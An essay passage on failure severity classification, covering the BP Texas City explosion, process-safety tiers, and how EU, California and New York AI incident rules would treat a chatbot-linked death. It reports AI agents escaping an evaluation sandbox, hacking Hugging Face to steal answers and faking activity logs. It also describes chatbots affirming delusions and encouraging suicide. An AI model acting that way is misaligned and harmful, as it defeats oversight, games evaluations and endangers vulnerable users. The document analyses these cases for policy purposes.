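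A low rating for occurrence can cancel out a high one for severity. The faults in the table are invented. The last column shows the action priority, a rating of high, medium or low that replaced the risk priority number in a 2019 handbook from the US-based Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the German car industry association (VDA).

| Fault | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Action priority |
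|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering joint comes apart | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 | High |
| Dashboard rattles | 3 | 7 | 7 | 147 | Low |
| Steering joint, with a better test | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 | Low |
| Loud wind noise | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 | Medium |

The old score gives the rattle higher priority than the steering joint, even though the joint could kill someone. Multiplying the ratings also has no good mathematical basis, because they only put faults in order, and a severity of 10 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 5.

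AIAG's 2008 manual already advised against acting only on faults that scored above a cut-off, and told teams to pay special attention to faults rated 9 or 10 for severity. The 2019 handbook that replaced it dropped the multiplication of ratings. Teams now look up each combination of ratings in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection.

The new method moves the steering joint to the top and the rattle to the bottom, but it does not always rank the deadlier fault higher. If the company improves its test so that the detection rating falls from 7 to 4, the steering joint's priority drops to low, below the wind noise. That is defensible if the test will catch the fault before anyone buys the car. If the company has overestimated its test, the priority will be wrong, and someone who reads only "low" won't know that the fault can kill.

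### Texas City: an injury rate as evidence against explosions

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a tower without letting any out, while a faulty indicator showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack. An idling pickup truck most likely ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Those killed were in and around temporary trailers, some within 40 metres of the equipment.

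The refinery's injury rate had been very good. The standard US measure counts recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers in a year and leaves out deaths. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP included deaths in its version but counted each one the same as an injury. At a site with 2,000 full-time workers, a death and a cut that needed stitches would each add 0.05 to the rate.

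In May 2004, a contractor died in a fall at the refinery. Two months later, managers told the head of BP's refining business that the site had achieved its "best ever" injury rate. This was true, but anyone who saw only the rate could not tell that a man had died. When a drug advertisement lists minor and grave side effects together, readers can at least see the grave ones.

More fundamentally, the explosion showed that the rate measured the wrong danger. At the board's urging, BP set up an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker, usually called the Baker panel. The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety hazards, such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety hazards involve releases of dangerous material or energy, which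 can kill many people at once. Handrails and seat belts reduce personal injuries but don't prevent a corroded pipe from leaking.

The panel found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable at its US refineries, which gave the company false confidence. The panel added that BP was not the only company to do this. It also found that BP merged figures as they moved up the company, so nobody at the level of the refining and marketing business could see how a particular refinery was doing.

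The Baker panel had instructions not to look for the cause of the explosion. The Chemical Safety Board did that, and it listed inadequate measurement of safety among the underlying causes. The board reported that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. The injury rate was also the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus plan in 2003 and 2004.

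But the number of times material escaped from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The same vent stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents. In a survey a few months before the explosion, workers said managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about a catastrophe. The site's 2005 plan warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 18 months.

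So BP already had a better measure than the injury rate and did not act on it. The board also blamed budget cuts, broken instruments and the probable exhaustion of operators who had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. Counting leaks separately would not have fixed these problems, but an executive who saw a 52 percent rise in leaks would have found it much harder to conclude that the refinery was getting safer.

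At a 2012 hearing, staff of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed several sites besides Texas City that had low injury rates and grave accidents. One was the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, which was about to receive a safety award from an industry association when seven workers died there in April 2010. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that the board also found that BP and its contractor Transocean had focused on injury rates before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded that same month and killed 11 people.

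These cases show that a disaster can happen at a site with a low injury rate. They are not evidence that a low rate makes one more likely, because the board investigates sites that have had accidents, not the many with low injury rates that have had none.

### Separate tiers for process safety

The Chemical Safety Board recommended in 2007 that the US oil industry develop separate measures of process safety. The industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, first published the resulting voluntary standard, *Recommended Practice 754*, in 2010. In testimony for the institute, Keim explained that Tier 1 of the standard's four tiers covers releases of material with greater consequences and Tier 2 covers those with lesser ones. Tier 3 counts challenges to safety systems, such as a pressure relief valve having to open. Tier 4 measures how well a company runs its safety work, such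 as whether it completes inspections on time.

The tiers separate process accidents such as explosions from ordinary workplace injuries such as sprained ankles. The American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) excludes slips, trips and falls unless they happen during an escape of material or the response to one. The top two tiers are meant for public reporting, and companies use the others internally.

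Manuel Gomez, the board's director of recommendations, welcomed the standard at the 2012 hearing but criticised much of it. His main complaint was that Tier 1 and Tier 2 events are so rare that many sites would report none or one in a year. A statistician from RAND calculated that the rate at even some plants with 500 to 1,000 workers would have to double before anyone could distinguish the change from chance. Small counts of catastrophic outputs would cause the same difficulty for an AI company.

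The lower tiers have plenty of events, but Gomez objected that each company could define them differently, so the same performance might earn an A at one site and a C minus at another. The standard also left out some events that could warn of worse ones, such as small leak fires that workers control with steam, and releases spread over more than an hour. The United Steelworkers union had walked out of the drafting committee in 2009 because it thought industry had too many seats.

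One board member, John Bresland, pointed out that a small number of serious incidents is good news, though it doesn't help anyone tell whether the danger is rising. Gomez's answer was to count more of the frequent events that come before a disaster.

Later editions also accounted for enormous differences in severity between Tier 1 events. According to *Process Safety Metrics*, a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineering body, the 2016 edition let companies weight events by severity, and the 2021 edition required them to. Companies still count the events in each tier, so the weights supplement the counts.

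The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) closed the matter, accepting the outcome as an acceptable alternative to what the board had asked for, but noted that the drafting committee still had no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups. Texas City moved faster, and by 2012 union representatives were largely running a programme there that tracked overdue inspections and near misses in more detail than the standard required.

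### Whether fewer minor accidents mean fewer deaths

BP's managers had some reason to think that a falling injury rate meant a safer refinery. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for a US insurance company, wrote that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. This ratio became famous as the accident triangle, and many safety managers took it to mean that reducing the minor accidents at the base would reduce the deaths at the top in proportion.

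Reducing minor failures prevents grave ones only where they share causes, and a ratio between the two can't establish that on its own. The imaginary restaurant made 199 trivial mistakes for each dangerous one, but cooking the steaks better would not have kept peanuts off an allergic customer's plate.

The accident files behind the triangle are also unavailable. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, could not find them when he reviewed Heinrich's work in 2011. He noted that Heinrich changed his account of the ratio between editions of his book, and that later editions applied it to accidents of the same kind involving the same person. There is no reason to expect such a ratio to predict refinery explosions from minor injuries such as cut fingers.

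National statistics fit the triangle poorly. From 2006 to 2019, the rate of recorded injuries in US private industry fell by more than a third, from 4.4 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers. The rate of deaths at work fell by only about a sixth, from 4.2 to 3.5 per 100,000. Some of the fall in injuries may reflect less complete reporting, since a sprain is easier to leave out of the records than a death. Also, many deaths at work result from road crashes or killings, which few factory safety programmes try to prevent.

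In a study of seven large companies that Don Martin and Alison Black reported in 2015, only about 21 percent of recorded injuries could plausibly have been fatal or life-changing. A worker bruised by a falling beam might have died if it had landed a few centimetres away, whereas one who twists an ankle on a kerb was never close to death. A company could therefore halve its injury rate by preventing twisted ankles without reducing the danger from falling beams.

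However, some research supports a version of the triangle. In 2018, Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore examined records from more than 25,000 US mining sites and found that sites with a higher number of less serious injuries were also more likely to have a death later. The strength of the link depended on which injuries they counted. Linda Bellamy's 2015 analysis of about 23,000 Dutch workplace accidents helps explain why. The ratio of minor to fatal accidents varied greatly between hazards, and less serious accidents gave useful information about more serious ones involving the same hazard.

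That fits Texas City, where eight earlier releases from the vent stack were excellent warnings of the explosion because they were the same failure without a spark. Falls and cut fingers gave no warning of it. Wang tried and failed to predict language models' grave errors from their minor ones, but the study used a mixture of factual mistakes, so it may have had the same flaw as the injury rate. A chatbot agreeing with a user's delusion, even when no harm follows, is probably a better warning of a death than a thousand errors about dates.

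### How far the schemes carry over to chatbots

An AI company could object that these classifications cover machines and drugs, whose harms are much easier to define. A plane that loses its hydraulics is in danger whoever is on board, but the severity of an AI output can't be judged from the words alone. "You are right, and your family does not understand you" might be useful dialogue for a novelist and dangerous for someone with psychosis.

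The FAA's definition of a failure condition includes the phase of flight and adverse weather, so the same broken part can belong in one class during take-off and another at cruising altitude. An AI company could likewise classify a chatbot's reply together with the situation in which it was given. Encouraging suicide in someone who has said they intend it would belong in the most serious class, regardless of what the person did next.

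This works less well when the chatbot cannot know the situation. A pilot can read the altitude from an instrument, but a user may never tell the chatbot about a psychiatric history. Harm can also build up over weeks of replies that a grader would judge harmless one by one, and none of the four schemes has a class for this kind of harm.

The aviation guidance exempts some evacuation equipment, such as emergency lighting, from the table of limits because so many different things can lead to an evacuation that regulators can't estimate its probability. The FAA instead requires particular design features or reliability tests. Similarly, a regulator that couldn't estimate how often chatbots worsen a crisis could still require a company to include certain safeguards and show that they work in long conversations.

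Aviation and AI companies also differ in how well they measure exposure. Airlines log their flight hours, whereas OpenAI had to estimate how many of its users were in distress. The contrast with medicine is weaker, because the FDA receives many reports of harm from doctors and patients without knowing how many people took the drug. It can't calculate a rate from the reports alone, so it uses them mainly to spot problems that need a proper study.

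Compulsory reporting doesn't capture everything either. The duty falls on drug companies, while reporting is mostly voluntary for US doctors. A 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir covered 37 studies from several countries and found that a typical reporting system missed about 94 percent of harmful drug reactions, and about 85 percent of serious ones. An AI company has an advantage over drug companies because it can read its own chat logs, but the logs usually end before anyone knows what happened to the user.

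Disputes about cause are the least convincing reason to reject the comparison. Patients who take drugs are usually ill already, so it is often unclear whether the drug or the illness harmed them. Drug regulators therefore accept reports of harm before anyone has established the cause. A report on Jonathan Gavalas could likewise record that he died after conversations in which Gemini allegedly encouraged him, and leave a court to decide whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

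### Classes drawn too low or too high

Classifying failures by severity gives companies a reason to choose a lower class. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of this software as "major", two classes below catastrophic. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. Pilots were unable to do so on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

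If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have forbidden a design that relied on one sensor. The lower rating may have been an honest mistake, but a company with a deadline has an interest in rating failures too low. Congress later told the FAA to make manufacturers document more clearly their assumptions about pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance carries out that instruction.

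A chatbot developer might make a similar assumption and give a dangerous reply a mild rating, expecting the user to check it or call the crisis line that appears below it. The FAA says it is not currently feasible to estimate the probability of errors by airline crews, who are trained professionals. Someone in a mental health crisis is much less predictable, so a cautious developer would rate the reply as though nobody would catch the problem.

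Outsiders can limit this kind of gaming by assigning the severity class themselves, as the FDA does for recalls. Automatic records also help. At the 2012 hearing, a Chemical Safety Board investigator said that some companies had alarms write directly to a database, so nobody had to decide whether an event was worth reporting.

Companies can also put too many events in the most serious category. They may do this out of caution, since a regulator is more likely to punish a missing report than an unnecessary one. In a 2016 study, FDA staff examined a random sample of 160 urgent safety reports from the thousands that cancer drug trials produce each year. Only 22 (14 percent) were informative. The rest took up time that reviewers needed to look for real dangers.

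An AI company that classified every conversation mentioning suicide as catastrophic would create the same problem on a far larger scale. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million people a week have such conversations. The few replies that encouraged someone to die would be almost impossible to find among those that offered sympathy and a hotline number. The most severe category has to be narrow enough for someone to read every case in it.

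## Severity classes in AI incident rules and company frameworks

Rules in Europe and three US states require AI developers to report their most serious incidents, and the largest developers publish their own tiers for dangerous capabilities. A company that responds to a death by saying that AI is imperfect therefore has more precise terms available. But the rules differ on which deaths count, and some of the legal severity classes are so narrow that they may contain no cases.

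The simplest scheme is in the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), which calls an event an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, property or rights, the environment, or critical infrastructure. The incident is serious if someone dies or the harm is otherwise serious, and it is a disaster if it may overwhelm a community's ability to cope. An event that could plausibly have led to an incident is a hazard, and one that could plausibly have led to a serious incident or a disaster is a serious hazard.

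Hazards include the near misses that give the best warning of a disaster. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user to kill himself and his sister stops him, the reply is still a serious hazard. But the OECD's definitions don't require anyone to report anything.

### The European Union: one death is enough

The EU AI Act gives legal force to a very similar class. It defines a serious incident as any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025).

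Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, they have 15 days to report, or 10 if the system may have caused a death, and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or infringes rights on a wide scale. This duty was originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

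A general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, so the more relevant duty is in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this group. Developers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce it began a year later.

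A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, sets deadlines that define "undue delay". Developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, including mental health. The report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. Companies tend to leave most of this out of their incident statements.

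### California and New York: mostly mass harm

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Any of these counts as a critical safety incident:

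- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), copies them or alters them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

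SB 53 sets a much higher bar for "catastrophic" than a single death. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

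New York's RAISE Act uses the same four kinds of incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has occurred. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has since enacted a similar law with an identical definition of a critical safety incident (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

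The first big test of California's definition came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from an isolated computing environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the evaluation. According to Mission Local, a state official told an August hearing that this "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody was hurt, so only the provision on deception could have applied. Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and that it would be even harder to show that the hack demonstrated a greater risk of mass harm. The evaluator METR later reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue but doesn't establish the greater risk of mass harm.

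The Office of Emergency Services defended the result, telling Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable in general, but this incident involved AI agents breaking out of their developer's restrictions, which is close to the law's main concern. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 that August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

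California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions a new law, signed in September, for certifying independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks. In November the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards. SB 53's annual review of its definitions covers which models and developers the law applies to, not which incidents they must report.

### Company tiers

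The companies' frameworks also focus on mass harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two tiers for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" tier if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and the "Critical" tier if it could open unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said its forthcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work involving the model.

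Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In the 2025 version of its policy, a model needs Level 3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour over the course of their interactions. Of all the tiers, this one comes closest to describing a chatbot that reinforces a user's delusion. But it concerns deliberate misuse and harm on a severe scale, so one user's death wouldn't qualify.

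All three companies use these tiers to decide what safeguards a model needs based on what it could do, not to grade what it has done. A model that contributed to a death could stay in the same tier, and its developer could truthfully say that the model had not reached any dangerous threshold.

### One death under each rule

Suppose a man talks to a popular chatbot for six weeks. It agrees with his growing delusions, gives him a crisis line number several times, and finally encourages him to end his life, which he does. His sister finds the conversations and sends them to the company. Assume the company and its model are large enough to fall under every rule, and that the man lived where those rules apply.

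| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must the company report the death? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | In force | Yes, if the model probably contributed | 10 days under the code |
| EU, high-risk systems | Original start date August 2026, delay proposed | Probably not | 10 days |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Almost certainly not | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Almost certainly not | 72 hours |
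| OECD definitions | No legal force | No, though it would be a serious incident | None |

In Europe, the Act covers indirect causes, which would weaken any argument by the company that the man was already ill and its chatbot made no difference. The consultancy RSM reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, an output that nudges a person towards a harmful choice counts as an indirect cause. Because the definition includes the word "incident", nobody has to prove a malfunction, so a death could qualify even if the chatbot did exactly what its designers intended, as the Gavalas family alleges about Gemini.

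In California, the family's best argument would be loss of control, because that provision requires only one death and SB 53 doesn't define the term. They could argue that a model is out of control if it encourages suicide against its developer's instructions. But the term usually refers to a system that escapes or acts independently of the people running it, which doesn't describe a chatbot responding to a user's messages very well. The provision on deception doesn't help either, because it requires the model to deceive its developer, and this one misled its user.

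Even if one chatbot fault contributed to 60 such deaths in separate conversations over a year, the answer would probably be the same. The total would exceed the law's figure of 50, but the deaths would hardly be "a single incident". That requirement is a serious weakness, because one fault can reach millions of users separately. Encouraging suicide is also a separate crime from murder in California, and it isn't on SB 53's list.

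### The gap between an error and a mass catastrophe

The state laws leave out the man's death mainly because of how it happened, and only partly because legislators wrote them for disasters. If a thief steals a model's weights and even one person breaks an arm as a result, the developer must report it.

One argument for that choice is that legislators wanted early warning of dangers that other institutions would miss, whereas a single death may already come before a coroner, a court or a consumer regulator. A wider definition could also overwhelm a small state office with reports, as happened with urgent safety reports from cancer drug trials. But a rule limited to deaths in which the company has good reason to suspect its chatbot contributed would produce far fewer reports than one covering every conversation about suicide. Courts also hear about a death only if somebody finds the chat logs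 and sues.

New York's and California's laws on companion chatbots cover the same conversations but fill little of the gap. Neither law, as first enacted, requires a company to report a death. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. It also requires regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, has similar requirements and lets people sue if a violation injures them. Its definition of a companion chatbot probably includes some general assistants.

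From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to tell the state each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The state will publish the data, but it will count referrals, not failures. The man in the example would add several referrals to the company's total, which wouldn't include his death. A high number could mean that the chatbot responds well to people in distress, that many of its users are in distress, or that it keeps giving out a phone number while a conversation gets worse.

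### What the public gets to see

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new model. Both laws keep incident reports confidential by exempting them from public records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual summary from January 2027, and New York's new AI office will do so from January 2028, but these summaries will include only anonymised and combined information. The EU rules don't require publication of individual reports either.

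California's first summary could easily list no critical safety incidents. That would be accurate, but a reader who didn't know how the term was defined might think no chatbot had contributed to a death that year. Similarly, Texas City's "best ever" injury rate did not reflect the death of a man there.

Even a full report to California might contain little information. The law requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to demand more. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, likewise urge California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York has gone further in one respect by letting its AI office write rules that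 require companies to report or publish more after an incident.

A company could therefore report a death to the EU as a serious incident and tell journalists that no model is perfect. None of these reporting rules requires the two accounts to match. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do forbid "materially false or misleading" statements, but only about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and whether it follows its own framework. Both laws exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, says a large developer may still argue that someone or something else was responsible for the harm. General laws against misleading consumers or investors could apply, but outsiders who can't see the report would struggle to use the discrepancy as evidence.

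The two accounts wouldn't necessarily contradict each other. A company can report a death because its chatbot may have contributed, and still honestly tell the press that it doesn't yet know whether the chatbot did. Under the Commission's template, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. The company could use similar wording in public and write, "We have reported this death to the European AI Office as a serious incident, which does not mean we accept that our product caused it." Readers would then know how seriously the company had classified the event.

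### The case for confidentiality

SB 53's stated reason for secrecy is that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hinder the response. This is persuasive for a security hole that other attackers could use before anyone fixes it. Deaths raise different concerns, because chat logs can expose the private life of someone who can't object, and detailed accounts of a suicide can put other vulnerable people at risk.

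Confidentiality may also give regulators better information. A company that expects every report to reach the press or be used in court will write as little as it can, and may avoid looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that a developer doesn't suffer for finding its own faults. They also point out that companies now attract more scrutiny by volunteering information than by keeping quiet.

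Confidential reports can still inform the public, as they do in aviation. Since 1976, NASA has run a system in which pilots and other aviation workers report safety problems, including their own mistakes. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. Pilots file reports partly because the Federal Aviation Administration generally agrees not to use them to punish the pilots.

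Removing names would protect an AI company less well, because there are only a few large developers and a widely reported death would be easy to recognise. Secrecy also prevents outside experts from examining the evidence. Arnold and Llerena say that public discussion of the Hugging Face hack helped people understand it, and much of that discussion came from researchers outside government. But most of the reasons for secrecy apply much more strongly to chat logs, security details and names than to a yearly count of deaths in which companies suspect that a chatbot played a part.
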